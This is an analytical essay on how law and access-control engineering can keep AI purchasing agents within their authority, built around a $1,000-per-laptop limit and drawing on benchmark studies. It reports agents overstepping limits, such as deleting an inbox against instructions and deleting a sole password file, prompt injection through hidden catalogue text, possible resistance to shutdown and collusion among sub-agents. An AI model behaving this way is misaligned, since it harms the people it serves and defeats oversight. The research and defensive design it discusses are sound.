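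The other weakness is that the standard model of an agent in computer science includes the agent and whoever sets its objective, but leaves out third parties such as the supplier. Agency law encourages human agents to say whom they represent, because an agent who conceals the principal becomes personally liable on the contract. A program has no such incentive. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale, which can leave a restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge. Desai and Riedl would therefore add loyalty and disclosure to the values that companies train into their models.

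### Loyalty that nobody owes

Describing these products in the language of agency may mislead their users. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission hosted on Inyoung Cheong's website, warns that the analogy invites "misplaced reliance". Consumers may assume that a product called an agent has a legal duty to put their interests first.

Often nobody has that duty. Someone who uses ChatGPT to look for cheap flights has no agent in the legal sense, because the software does not deal with anyone else on their behalf. Someone who books through an airline's own software agent is the third party, and the software represents the airline. Another example in the paper is LitAI, a hypothetical literary agency that uses software to pitch authors' manuscripts to publishers. The author's agent in this case is the company, not the software.

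*Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the idea that LitAI's software could be even a sub-agent. A sub-agent must be answerable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's, but the software has no assets, and its developer's instructions override the author's. The only plausible arrangement left is for LitAI to take full responsibility for what its software does. But LitAI's terms of service may cap its liability or require arbitration, and most authors will accept them without bargaining. California's licensing law for human talent agents restricts some conflicts of interest, but most of the work software agents do, such as managing email, has no comparable law.

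This warning concerns the inward-looking rules, so a court could accept it and still use apparent authority to decide whether the laptop supplier gets paid. Even on loyalty, companies may have less freedom than the paper suggests. Under section 8.06, a principal's consent excuses disloyal conduct only if the agent has disclosed the material facts and the consent covers a specific transaction or a predictable type of transaction. A vague clause in LitAI's terms might not excuse a secret commission from a publisher. The phonograph buyer would have a harder case, because they would first have to prove that the company behind the software had agreed to act as their agent.

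## The view that agency law is needed but not enough

Even if courts applied agency law to software as its supporters want, the laptop agent could still order at $1,150. A court would rule afterward, and only on who pays. Kolt finds the concepts of agency law useful for describing what goes wrong with software agents, but he does not argue that a program can be an agent in law. He doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on programs.

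The argument has four premises:

1. Agency law mostly assigns consequences after an agent has acted.
2. It prevents bad acts chiefly by influencing agents who fear those consequences.
3. Software has no assets to lose and no fear of losing them.
4. Many of its failures come from incompetence, which a duty of loyalty does not cure.

If all four are true, agency law can help divide the cost of a bad order but can do little by itself to prevent another.

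### Prevention through fear

Rasmusen, the economist who analysed authority by asking who could avoid a mistake most cheaply, wrote that economists try to give agents the right incentives, while lawyers work out how to "mop up" the damage. Kolt thinks this understates what the law does. The duty of loyalty also requires agents to disclose conflicts of interest before any harm occurs, and an agent who is unsure what an instruction means may have to ask. The law therefore acts mostly, but not only, after harm has occurred, as the first premise states.

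But even these early duties rely on consequences for agents who ignore them. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, who wrote that the "functional core of fiduciary obligation is deterrence". Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared this deterrence to the way the criminal law punishes bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the law as policing loyalty and care through remedies against the human agent. A human buyer tempted to pay $1,150 per laptop knows they could owe the firm $15,000.

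Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, point out that courts usually back their orders with penalties for contempt, and that ordering a robot to stop doing something will often be difficult. Kolt quotes their remark that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A penalty can deter a robot only if somebody has programmed the robot to take the penalty into account.

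The firm could tell its laptop agent that it will have to pay for any overspending itself. This might make a $115,000 order less likely, but the threat would be one more instruction in a long prompt, with the same weakness as "no more than $1,000 each". Kolt mentions limited but growing evidence that some AI agents pursue something like self-interest. If they do, that is another reason to worry about them, and a lawsuit still might not deter them.

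### Failures of competence

*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a buyer who overbills the principal and keeps the difference. The duty of loyalty exists to stop such conduct, but the laptop agent in variant B only misread a listing and kept nothing for itself.

Kolt argues that incentives don't fix the problem when an agent lacks competence rather than motivation. His example is a customer service agent that gets a company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar situation. Greed also doesn't explain the mistakes in a 2025 case that Desai and Riedl mention, in which Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its office. People talked the software into selling at a loss. It also turned down an offer that would have brought a large profit, and it stocked up on tungsten cubes for a fridge meant for food and drink.

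However, human agents owe care and competence as well as loyalty, so the fourth premise is only partly right. A duty of competence improves a broker's work because the broker can study laptops, ask a colleague or turn the job down. Software might do some of these things, but only if someone has built or instructed it to, and the threat of paying compensation gives it no reason to.

The contrast with people is also weaker than it seems, because many human agents are honest but incompetent. Kolt supports his claim about software with an example rather than a count of cases. Variant A fits neither category well, because an agent that reads the price limit correctly but puts the deadline first has not misunderstood anything and has nothing to gain.

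### Watching and stopping an agent

A principal who can't deter an agent can still monitor it. Monitoring is difficult even with people, because principals often hire agents for skills they lack themselves. Kolt thinks software agents are harder still to monitor, because they may work at superhuman speed and do things nobody expected. Some of their work is also hard to judge, such as business decisions for an online shop. He cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see a basic problem in asking humans to check systems built to outperform them.

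An employee of the laptop firm could easily check one order for 100 laptops, but not thousands of small orders a day. Other programs could check those. Kolt considers this promising but risky, because the checking programs can fail in the same ways as the agents, and people who trust the checks may rely on agents more. He adds that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. However, a program that can hold an order until somebody approves it, rather than only send alerts, could prevent some mistakes.

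The principal can also end the relationship. Kolt expects this to be difficult where shutting an agent down would be very costly, or where the agent can resist. Neither seems likely for a purchasing agent, whose login the firm could cancel more easily than it could dismiss an employee. His doubts about enforcement are therefore much more convincing for penalties than for termination. But termination may come too late. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene in time.

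### Open questions about sub-agents

Kolt thinks the Restatement's rule on when an agent may appoint a sub-agent might be adapted to software, but he leaves several questions open, including whether a program may appoint a human. OpenAI has described how researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from bots.

Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the program that appointed it or to the human principal as well. The answer could change the outcome in variant C. If the sub-agent reports its $1,150 price only to the first agent, the warning goes to the program that dropped the limit. If it also reports the price to the firm before ordering, an employee who knows the limit can stop the purchase. But every report gives the firm's staff more to read, which brings back the problem of monitoring.

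Kolt also asks what a sub-agent should do when the first agent's interests conflict with the principal's. The sub-agent may know far more than the principal about what is going on. Sub-agents might also collude with each other. He expects agency law to help with these questions but not to answer them fully.

### What a ruling on authority leaves undecided

A court that knew exactly what the firm allowed would probably find the order in variant B authorised, but the firm would still have 100 laptops it cannot use. The same difficulty arose in a real case, *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine's software was supposed to close out customers' positions, so asking whether it had authority would not have explained what was wrong with trades so far from the market price. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) argues that the doctrine of mistake did not resolve the dispute either.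 It proposes that courts reshape the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets them set aside some deals that take unfair advantage of one side.

A ruling that an order was unauthorised only moves the loss from the firm to the new supplier. The firm need not pay, but the supplier may already have spent money preparing and shipping the laptops, and it cannot recover that money from a program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the claim that an agent exceeded its authority among the arguments principals typically use to escape liability.

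Agency law might even reward carelessness. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that if a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on control, companies could avoid liability by not controlling their software. This is a good argument against copying that rule, but a weaker one against agency law as a whole, because under the Restatement, principals are also liable for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent.

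### Inclusivity, visibility and liability

Kolt proposes three principles for new technical and legal infrastructure. One of them, inclusivity, is that agents should serve a wider set of interests than their users' alone. An agent that pursues only its user's profits might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy products that do great environmental damage. Interests can also conflict when two customers' agents come from the same company and bargain with each other. Trust law, which can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially, is a possible model, but Kolt does not settle whose interests should count. The principle could also make overspending harder to judge, because an agent that gave weight to the supplier's interests would have another reason to pay more than $1,000.

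Visibility is more immediately useful. Kolt discusses proposals for identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, real-time tracking, and logs of what agents do. Outside auditors could also inspect the code and training data of the underlying models. Software can keep a detailed record automatically, which is an advantage over people. In the laptop case, a log could distinguish variant A from variant C by showing whether the program that placed the order received the price limit. The log would be a less reliable guide to why the program ignored the limit, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

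To assign liability, Kolt would look at which of the designers, operators and users could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to repair it. He would adapt the Restatement's rule on negligent selection and supervision to apply to these parties. The rule covers only foreseeable harm, and he questions whether that limit suits such unpredictable software. The law also holds specialised people to a higher standard. Kolt warns that doing the same with specialised software agents might lead large developers to leave building them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

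### Dahiyat's three generations

In *Law and software agents*, Dahiyat (2021) objects to treating programs as "either legal persons or nothing". He would apply different standards of responsibility to attended software that acts automatically and unattended software that acts autonomously. His 2020 article divides agents into three generations.

The first generation of agents does simple tasks within preset limits. BargainFinder, an early shopping agent, compared the prices of music CDs and left the buying to the user. Dahiyat accepts the tool view for such programs, except in some cases, such as when the other side could not reasonably have believed that the user consented. If a programmer's or supplier's technical fault caused a loss, the user could try to recover it from whoever was at fault.

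Second-generation programs make their own decisions. Kasbah, built at the MIT Media Lab, looked for buyers and sellers, negotiated with them and made deals by itself. For these programs, Dahiyat proposes trading companies with enough capital and technical staff. The agents would act in the company's name, and other traders could check them in an online register. Shareholders would risk only what they had invested. International trade bodies would draft standard contract terms, and users would have a short time to review a deal and correct errors.

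In Dahiyat's account, the third generation does not exist yet. Once programs are reliable enough for the law to treat them, rather than their users, as the source of an act, he would give them legal personality and assets and apply agency law to them.

The laptop agent belongs in the second generation, since it chooses a supplier and agrees a price. Under Dahiyat's scheme, the agent's user would not bear every loss alone, which is attractive if the user is a consumer with little control over the software. But the same program might be supervised in the morning and unattended at night, and the supplier would see identical orders. The supplier could learn from a register who runs the agent, though probably not whether anyone was watching it. Limited liability also leaves the supplier to bear the rest of the loss if the trading company runs out of money.

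### Giving software its own assets

Some scholars would make programs legal persons now. A program could then own money, make contracts and be liable for its debts, which would limit the user's liability. Lack of consciousness need not rule this out. Dahiyat points out that companies are legal persons without being conscious, and that some legal systems have recognised temples and idols as persons while denying that status to slaves.

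His objections are more practical. It is unclear whether the legal person would be the hardware or the code, and a program can make copies that nobody can tell apart. Legal personality also does not guarantee the capacity to make contracts. Infants, for example, are legal persons but lack that capacity. Above all, someone would have to provide the program's money. If the user provides it and must add more whenever it runs out, the user still bears the whole loss. The law could cap the user's contribution, but the supplier would then bear whatever the program couldn't pay.

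Owning money would not deter a program that doesn't care about it. Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, objects that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. A shopping agent that could keep commissions would have a reason to recommend the seller that paid them, which the duty of loyalty forbids. Kolt adds that an agent made to value its freedom might resist being shut down.

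This objection is convincing against giving programs legal personality to deter them. A fund could still pay suppliers even if its balance had no effect on the program's behavior, but insurance held by the user could do the same without making the program a legal person.

### People behind the software can still lose money

Defenders of agency law can accept that penalties do not deter software, because its developers and deployers can still lose money and can change how it works. In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2017) proposes treating some algorithms as "constructive agents" when they do the work of human agents in making contracts. A company could then be said to have authorised or ratified the resulting deals, and Scholz argues that connecting the program's acts to the company's intent makes the company more accountable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that some scholars would similarly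 hold developers liable for harm their products cause, in the hope that the financial risk will lead developers to design safer products.

Desai and Riedl give an example of this response. The head of an online company used AI for advertising and customer service, and the software sometimes quoted the wrong prices. He bore the cost by honouring those prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors, as the defenders predict. This is only one case, though, and he may have been protecting his reputation more than avoiding lawsuits.

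The reply works best when liability falls on someone who can fix the problem. *Liability for Robots* observes that a driver can react to a burst tyre, but an ordinary car owner can do little about faulty code in a self-driving car. Making a consumer pay for a shopping agent's mistakes would also do little to improve the agent. Kolt's liability principle already reflects this, so he and the defenders mostly disagree about how much prevention to expect from liability.

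Liability can give a developer a reason to prevent bad orders, but the developer still has to work out how. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes one proposal, "Law-Following AI", which would refuse illegal actions even when its principal asked for them. That would not have stopped the laptop order, because paying $1,150 for a laptop is legal.

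## The view that limits must be enforced by the systems agents act through

Security engineers would enforce the $1,000 limit in a separate program that the model cannot override. The program would check each order the purchasing agent proposes and block any above the limit before it reaches the supplier. The supplier would never receive the $115,000 laptop order, so no court would have to decide who pays for it.

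Enforcing limits through these systems avoids the problem with deterrence, because a refusal works just as well on an agent that penalties don't deter. It also prevents overspending whether the agent misread the limit, put the deadline first or followed instructions that a stranger planted on a web page.

A limit in a prompt works only if the agent reads it correctly and gives it enough weight. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that software outside the model should therefore enforce a rule such as "always ask before deleting".

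### The confused deputy

Passwords and account limits are not enough, because an agent can misuse valid permissions. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that someone leads into using its valid authority for a purpose no one approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program acts with authority that the requester may not have.

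Suppose a supplier's catalogue page contains hidden instructions for purchasing agents to add a $100 warranty to each $850 laptop. If the agent obeys, the supplier has used the agent's authority to spend the firm's money, which the supplier had no right to do itself. The order still comes from the right account, with the right password, at a price below the limit. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection, and Surapani and colleagues treat it as a variant of the confused deputy. Muruaga cites a public competition in which attackers got all 13 leading models to comply at least occasionally.

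An agent can also do harm by combining permissions. The firm might let its agent read confidential budgets and email suppliers because both help it buy laptops. But the agent could then tell a supplier how much the firm is willing to pay. A system that checks each action separately would allow both.

### From identity to revocation

The engineers' remedy starts with giving the agent its own identity. Many people let agents use their passwords, so a supplier cannot tell whether an employee or a program placed an order. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that sharing credentials leaves gaps in accountability. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that agents should prove they are acting for a user while remaining distinguishable from that user.

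The firm then issues a credential for one task, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The usual technology is OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without handing over their password. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains that the account holder consents and a server issues a token, a digital pass that records what the program may do and for how long. Newer extensions can add conditions that a basic token leaves out, such as "laptops only, at most $1,000 each and $100,000 in total, until the end of the month". If the ordering system checked each item against that token, it would reject the hidden warranty.

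When the purchasing agent gives work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive a more limited token, not a copy of the purchasing agent's. In OAuth token exchange, an agent presents its token to the server and gets a new one for the next step. The new token can record that the sub-agent acts for the purchasing agent, which acts for the firm. But Muruaga points out that recording a delegation chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. The standard does not define how much less each sub-agent should be allowed to do.

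Macaroon-style tokens make it easier to narrow permissions. A cryptographic seal ties each condition to the earlier ones, so anyone holding the token can add a condition, but removing one breaks the seal. The purchasing agent could add "this supplier only" without going back to the server. In variant C, the sub-agent's token would still contain the price limit even if the agent forgot to mention it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes systems that choose a token's permissions by how well they match a task description. The seal stops later agents from widening those permissions, but it cannot correct a bad initial choice.

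A token does nothing unless a system checks it when the agent acts. Surapani and colleagues want a check at every use of a tool instead of one broad permission at the beginning. The supplier's website may be unable to enforce a price limit per laptop, so the firm would probably run its own gateway, a program that every order must pass through. The gateway should also hold the supplier password so the agent cannot go around it. Agents that operate a browser directly are harder to control because, South warns, they bypass the checks built for ordinary connections between programs.

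Finally, the firm must be able to revoke the permission. Cancelling the purchasing agent's login may not be enough, because a sub-agent can continue working after the first agent has changed its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that records which agents received permission from which others. When someone withdraws a permission, VERA cuts off the agents that depended on it, unless they have another independent permission. Tokens that expire quickly reduce the harm if nobody remembers to revoke them.

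### Calculating what a sub-agent may do

*Bounded Agents* expresses scope narrowing as a formula. An agent's scope has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A is the types of action it may take, and D is the classes of data it may handle. X lists pairs of actions that it may not combine in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the new agent's scope is what its delegator's scope and its own role have in common:

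S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the agent at step i of the delegation chain and pᵢ₋₁ is its delegator. The operation ⊓ keeps the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and the prohibited pairs that appear in either:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Suppose the purchasing agent may search catalogues, place orders and email suppliers, and the sub-agent's role allows it to search, order and issue refunds. The sub-agent can search and order, but it cannot email suppliers because its role does not include that, and it cannot issue refunds because the purchasing agent had no permission to do so that it could pass on. If the purchasing agent may not both read confidential files and email outsiders, the same ban applies to every agent further down the chain. The gateway works out these limits, so they do not depend on what the agents tell each other.

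Each session also has a delegation budget with six ceilings:

B = (δmax, βmax, ρmax, σmax, κ, costmax)

In order, they limit how many times agents can pass the work on, the total potential damage or "blast radius", irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains, and computing cost. To measure blast radius, administrators score each resource from 0 to 1 based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the effects are to undo, and how sensitive the data is. With Muruaga's default weights, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and sending an external email scores 0.78.

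An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is within its scope and the resource's score fits within what remains of the agent's blast-radius ceiling. A sub-agent inherits the amount its delegator has already used, and its ceiling cannot be higher than the delegator's. Its scope and remaining allowance therefore cannot grow at a handover, and Muruaga uses this to prove that potential damage cannot grow either. The proof holds even if an attacker takes over the sub-agent, but it assumes that the gateway is secure.

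### The laptop order at the gateway

None of the six ceilings is an amount of money, and the published model does not check details such as the price of an order. It would allow variant A, because ordering from this supplier is permitted, unless it required human approval for such a large order. Other systems already check such details. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which restricts where sensitive values in a request can come from and keeps requests within a budget.

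The firm could extend the formula with a total cap of $100,000 and a unit limit of $1,000. Each sub-agent would get the lower of its delegator's limit and its own. The gateway would then treat these orders as follows:

| Order | Unit price | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A: 100 laptops at $1,150 | Too high | $115,000, too high | Refused |
| 80 laptops at $1,150 | Too high | $92,000, allowed | Refused |
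| 120 laptops at $1,000 | Allowed | $120,000, too high | Refused |
| Variant B: 100 unsuitable laptops at $950 | Allowed | $95,000, allowed | Accepted |
| Variant C: sub-agent orders 100 at $1,150 | Too high | $115,000, too high | Refused |

In variant C, the sub-agent still has no information about the price limit. Even if its role allowed $1,500 per laptop, the gateway would apply the lower limit of $1,000.

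The total has to cover all the agents working on the purchase. If the first agent has spent $40,000, its sub-agent has $60,000 left. If two sub-agents order at the same moment, the gateway must process the orders one at a time, or each could spend the same $60,000.

Narrowing can also go too far. Muruaga suggests reducing the blast-radius ceiling by 30% at each handover as a cautious default. If the firm applied the same reduction to its spending limit, the sub-agent would have only $70,000 and could not place a legitimate order for 100 laptops at $950 each.

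Muruaga tested the published model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The test inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate step, so the result did not depend on whether the language model resisted the attack. No attempt to send out data or money succeeded with the gateway, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the type of task. But the agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a human approving risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them.

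The protection depends heavily on the rules that people write. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one prohibited pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action with harmful details. An order at the wrong price is also a permitted action with harmful details, so the firm needs its extra limits too.

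### Orders that pass every check

Variant B passes because the quantity, price, supplier and date are all correct. The firm could add a compatibility check, but someone would have to think of it beforehand. *Bounded Agents* states that its model does not determine "whether a single authorized action is the right one".

Purpose is hard to encode for the same reason. Muruaga's gateway can compare an action with a task that the user declared in advance, but only by matching the action's type and the resource against lists. In the AgentDojo tests, 18 attacks got through, and 14 of them used a type of action that the user's real task also needed. Most of these created calendar events, and the gateway had no way to check whether the user wanted them.

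Tact is even harder for a system to enforce. An agent with permission to email suppliers might threaten one with a bad review unless it lowers its price. Its permissions cover both the recipient and the type of action, and the discount may even help the agent stay under the price limit.

When some limits are implied, the system can allow too much or too little. If the firm cancels the expansion that the laptops were for, the agent's authority to buy may end, but its token stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it. If the only suitable laptops on the last day of the month cost $1,005, the gateway would refuse the purchase, even though the firm might gladly pay the extra $5. Desai and Riedl's assistant, who had implied authority to pay $150 for an urgent courier, would have the same problem if a system rejected every expense not approved in writing.

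A natural compromise is for the gateway to ask a person in unclear cases. That works only if people refuse the requests they should refuse.

### When users write the rules

Yan tested whether people could protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, covering email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

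One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, stopping 39.6% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 59.6% when people reviewed everything and 53.9% when the model reviewed actions first. Only the difference from reviewing everything remained significant after statistical correction. Participants completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs. Writing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but it did not reliably save time when setup time was included.

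The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Even for private information, where every action in the simulation was unnecessary, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and 10 chose "never".

The group with model review had a similar problem. The model referred all seven unnecessary actions to every participant, but people still approved 46% of them. Detecting overreach was therefore not enough to prevent it when the person making the final decision was inclined to agree.

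It is debatable whether an approved action is still overreach. In agency law, a user who knowingly agrees to a lounge pass has authorised it, even if the original task did not require one. Some participants may have liked the idea, especially since they were not spending real money. But their approvals did not always match what they had said they wanted. In 56 cases, someone in the rule-writing group was asked about an action they had said before the simulation that the agent should never take. They approved it in 24.

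The study's four categories were also broad, so "ask" may have been a reasonable choice for people who could not write "never spend more than $20". Late in the study, Yan added participants to the rule-writing group only, although the results were similar without them. The laptop firm is in a better position because its staff can set a firm price limit, which leaves nobody to persuade at the last moment.

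### What official bodies ask for

In the United States, NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out a possible project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, still invites comments and offers no finished guideline for agents. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses instead of "AI".)

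The August post nevertheless gives fairly specific advice. Agents should have their own identities and short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and those permissions should shrink as agents delegate. NIST also warns against relying too much on human approval, because frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. Yan's results only partly fit this warning, because the people who received the most requests blocked the most overreach. However, the simulation covered only 18 actions, too few to show what happens after months of requests.

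In September, NIST (2026) published the final version of its more general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens.

Singapore has gone further with guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June. The framework distinguishes erroneous actions from unauthorised ones, which it defines as actions outside an agent's permitted scope or authority, such as skipping an approval required by company policy. It recommends that organisations limit agents' access to tools and outside systems, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible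 actions. It also recommends that organisations regularly check that the people giving approval are still paying attention, for instance by monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond.

In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends giving the agent its own credentials. Where possible, it also prefers approval steps built into the system over instructions in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

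The framework describes Dayos, an automation company that sorts its internal IT requests by risk. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not act on the riskiest 10%. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates a contract or sale, so it would be sensible to require approval for the laptop order. A person who knew what software the firm used might even catch the mistake in variant B, if the approval request named the laptop model as well as the price.

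## Do agents that can do more overstep more?

Every safeguard described so far takes time or money, and firms would need fewer of them if more capable agents kept within their limits. Some people expect this because a more capable model should understand instructions better, just as an experienced buyer knows that a $1,000 limit does not allow a $1,150 purchase. Others expect the opposite, because each new function gives an agent another way to exceed a limit.

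The two sides often mean different things by "can do more". A better model gives an agent more ability, while a new tool or account gives it more technical permission. The experiments below compare models and harnesses but mostly leave the available tools unchanged, so they are better evidence about ability than about permission.

### Rates and totals

People can also disagree because some look at the rate of oversteps and others at the total. The expected total is the number of tasks times the share in which the agent oversteps. Suppose the laptop firm's agent handles 50 purchases a month and oversteps in 10% of them, or five times. The firm then buys a better agent that oversteps in only 2% of purchases, trusts it more, and gives it 1,000 purchases a month. The rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the total has risen from five to 20 a month.

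Neither number measures severity. Twenty orders that each exceed the limit by a dollar matter less than one deleted database. Firms also tend to give their most trusted agents the accounts where an error would do the most damage.

### What AuthorizationBench measured

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They found the cases in online forums, news reports, policy documents and research. They turned each case into a task and wrote 242 variations that changed the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for 286 tasks in total. Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, which made 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

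Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely. In OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 at high effort in 26.6%, though both completed about 95% of their tasks. Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between completing tasks and overstepping was zero, so a buyer could not use an agent's completion rate to judge whether it would keep to its instructions.

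More reasoning did not help overall either. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The stakes didn't make much difference either. In 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden action directly caused harm in one version but not the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

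Another 87 pairs compared malicious instructions hidden in the agent's surroundings with ordinary pressures, such as a shortcut easier than the permitted route. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions. One possible reason is that developers train models to recognise hidden instructions, whereas a tempting shortcut does not look like an attack.

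Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because an agent may ask more often in runs where it is already being careful. The user was also a program instructed to refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas the people in Yan's study of user-written policies were much more agreeable. In 68.4% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it asked its first question only after it had overstepped.

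### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an agent will overstep in one of every five tasks a user delegates applies only to tasks like theirs. They started from known failures, put some pressure on the agent in every task, and made sure that nothing blocked the forbidden action. Most everyday tasks don't put that kind of pressure on an agent, and many systems would block at least some of the forbidden actions.

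Other features of the test probably lower the number. The judges looked only for forbidden actions that the designers had listed, so an agent could overstep in an unexpected way and still pass. Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short for problems that develop over days. It is hard to say how far these effects offset those that raise the number, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often a firm's agent will overstep.

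Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, and 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs had at least one overstep. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would be about 47%. Agents therefore seem to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. This suggests another reason for caution, since a firm that uses its agent for one kind of purchase could see almost no oversteps or a great many, depending on the purchase.

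### A benchmark in which abler models overstep more

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite result in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that took some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record already contains everything the agent needs. One agent writes the email from that record, while another also searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve it.

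Across 13 models, those that completed more tasks also tended to overstep more, with a correlation of 0.86. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Most of the tasks did not require overstepping, since at least one model completed 86% of them without it.

The two benchmarks conflict less than these results suggest, because only Cao and colleagues tested very weak models. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of tasks. An agent that can barely do the work has few chances to exceed its authority. Among the six models that completed more than 90% of Cao and colleagues' tasks, overstepping varied widely and had no obvious link to completion. The largest Qwen model overstepped in 43% of runs, while a much smaller one completed about as many tasks and overstepped in 61%.

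Judging from both studies, overstepping seems to increase when models first become competent enough to act, and after that to depend mostly on something other than competence. Cao and colleagues found no significant link between success and overstepping in individual runs after controlling for model family and subject area.

Their tests of different harnesses also show that a low rate of overstepping can mislead. A harness that made the agent plan before acting cut one model's overstepping from 61% to 8%. But even among runs without an overstep, the share of completed tasks fell from 94% to 23%. Much of the apparent improvement came from the agent completing fewer tasks.

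Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, and how they built it also affects the comparison between models. They screened tasks with trial runs by two models, looking for those on which at least two of eight runs overstepped. One of these models was the Qwen model that later overstepped at the highest rate, which the screening may partly explain. A person checked 20 of the finished tasks and found problems with the permitted route in six.

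### The same model in different harnesses

Programmers give coding agents broad access to their computers, so a misunderstanding can destroy files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these products on 500 harmless requests in about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy a folder containing rubbish, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the password file.

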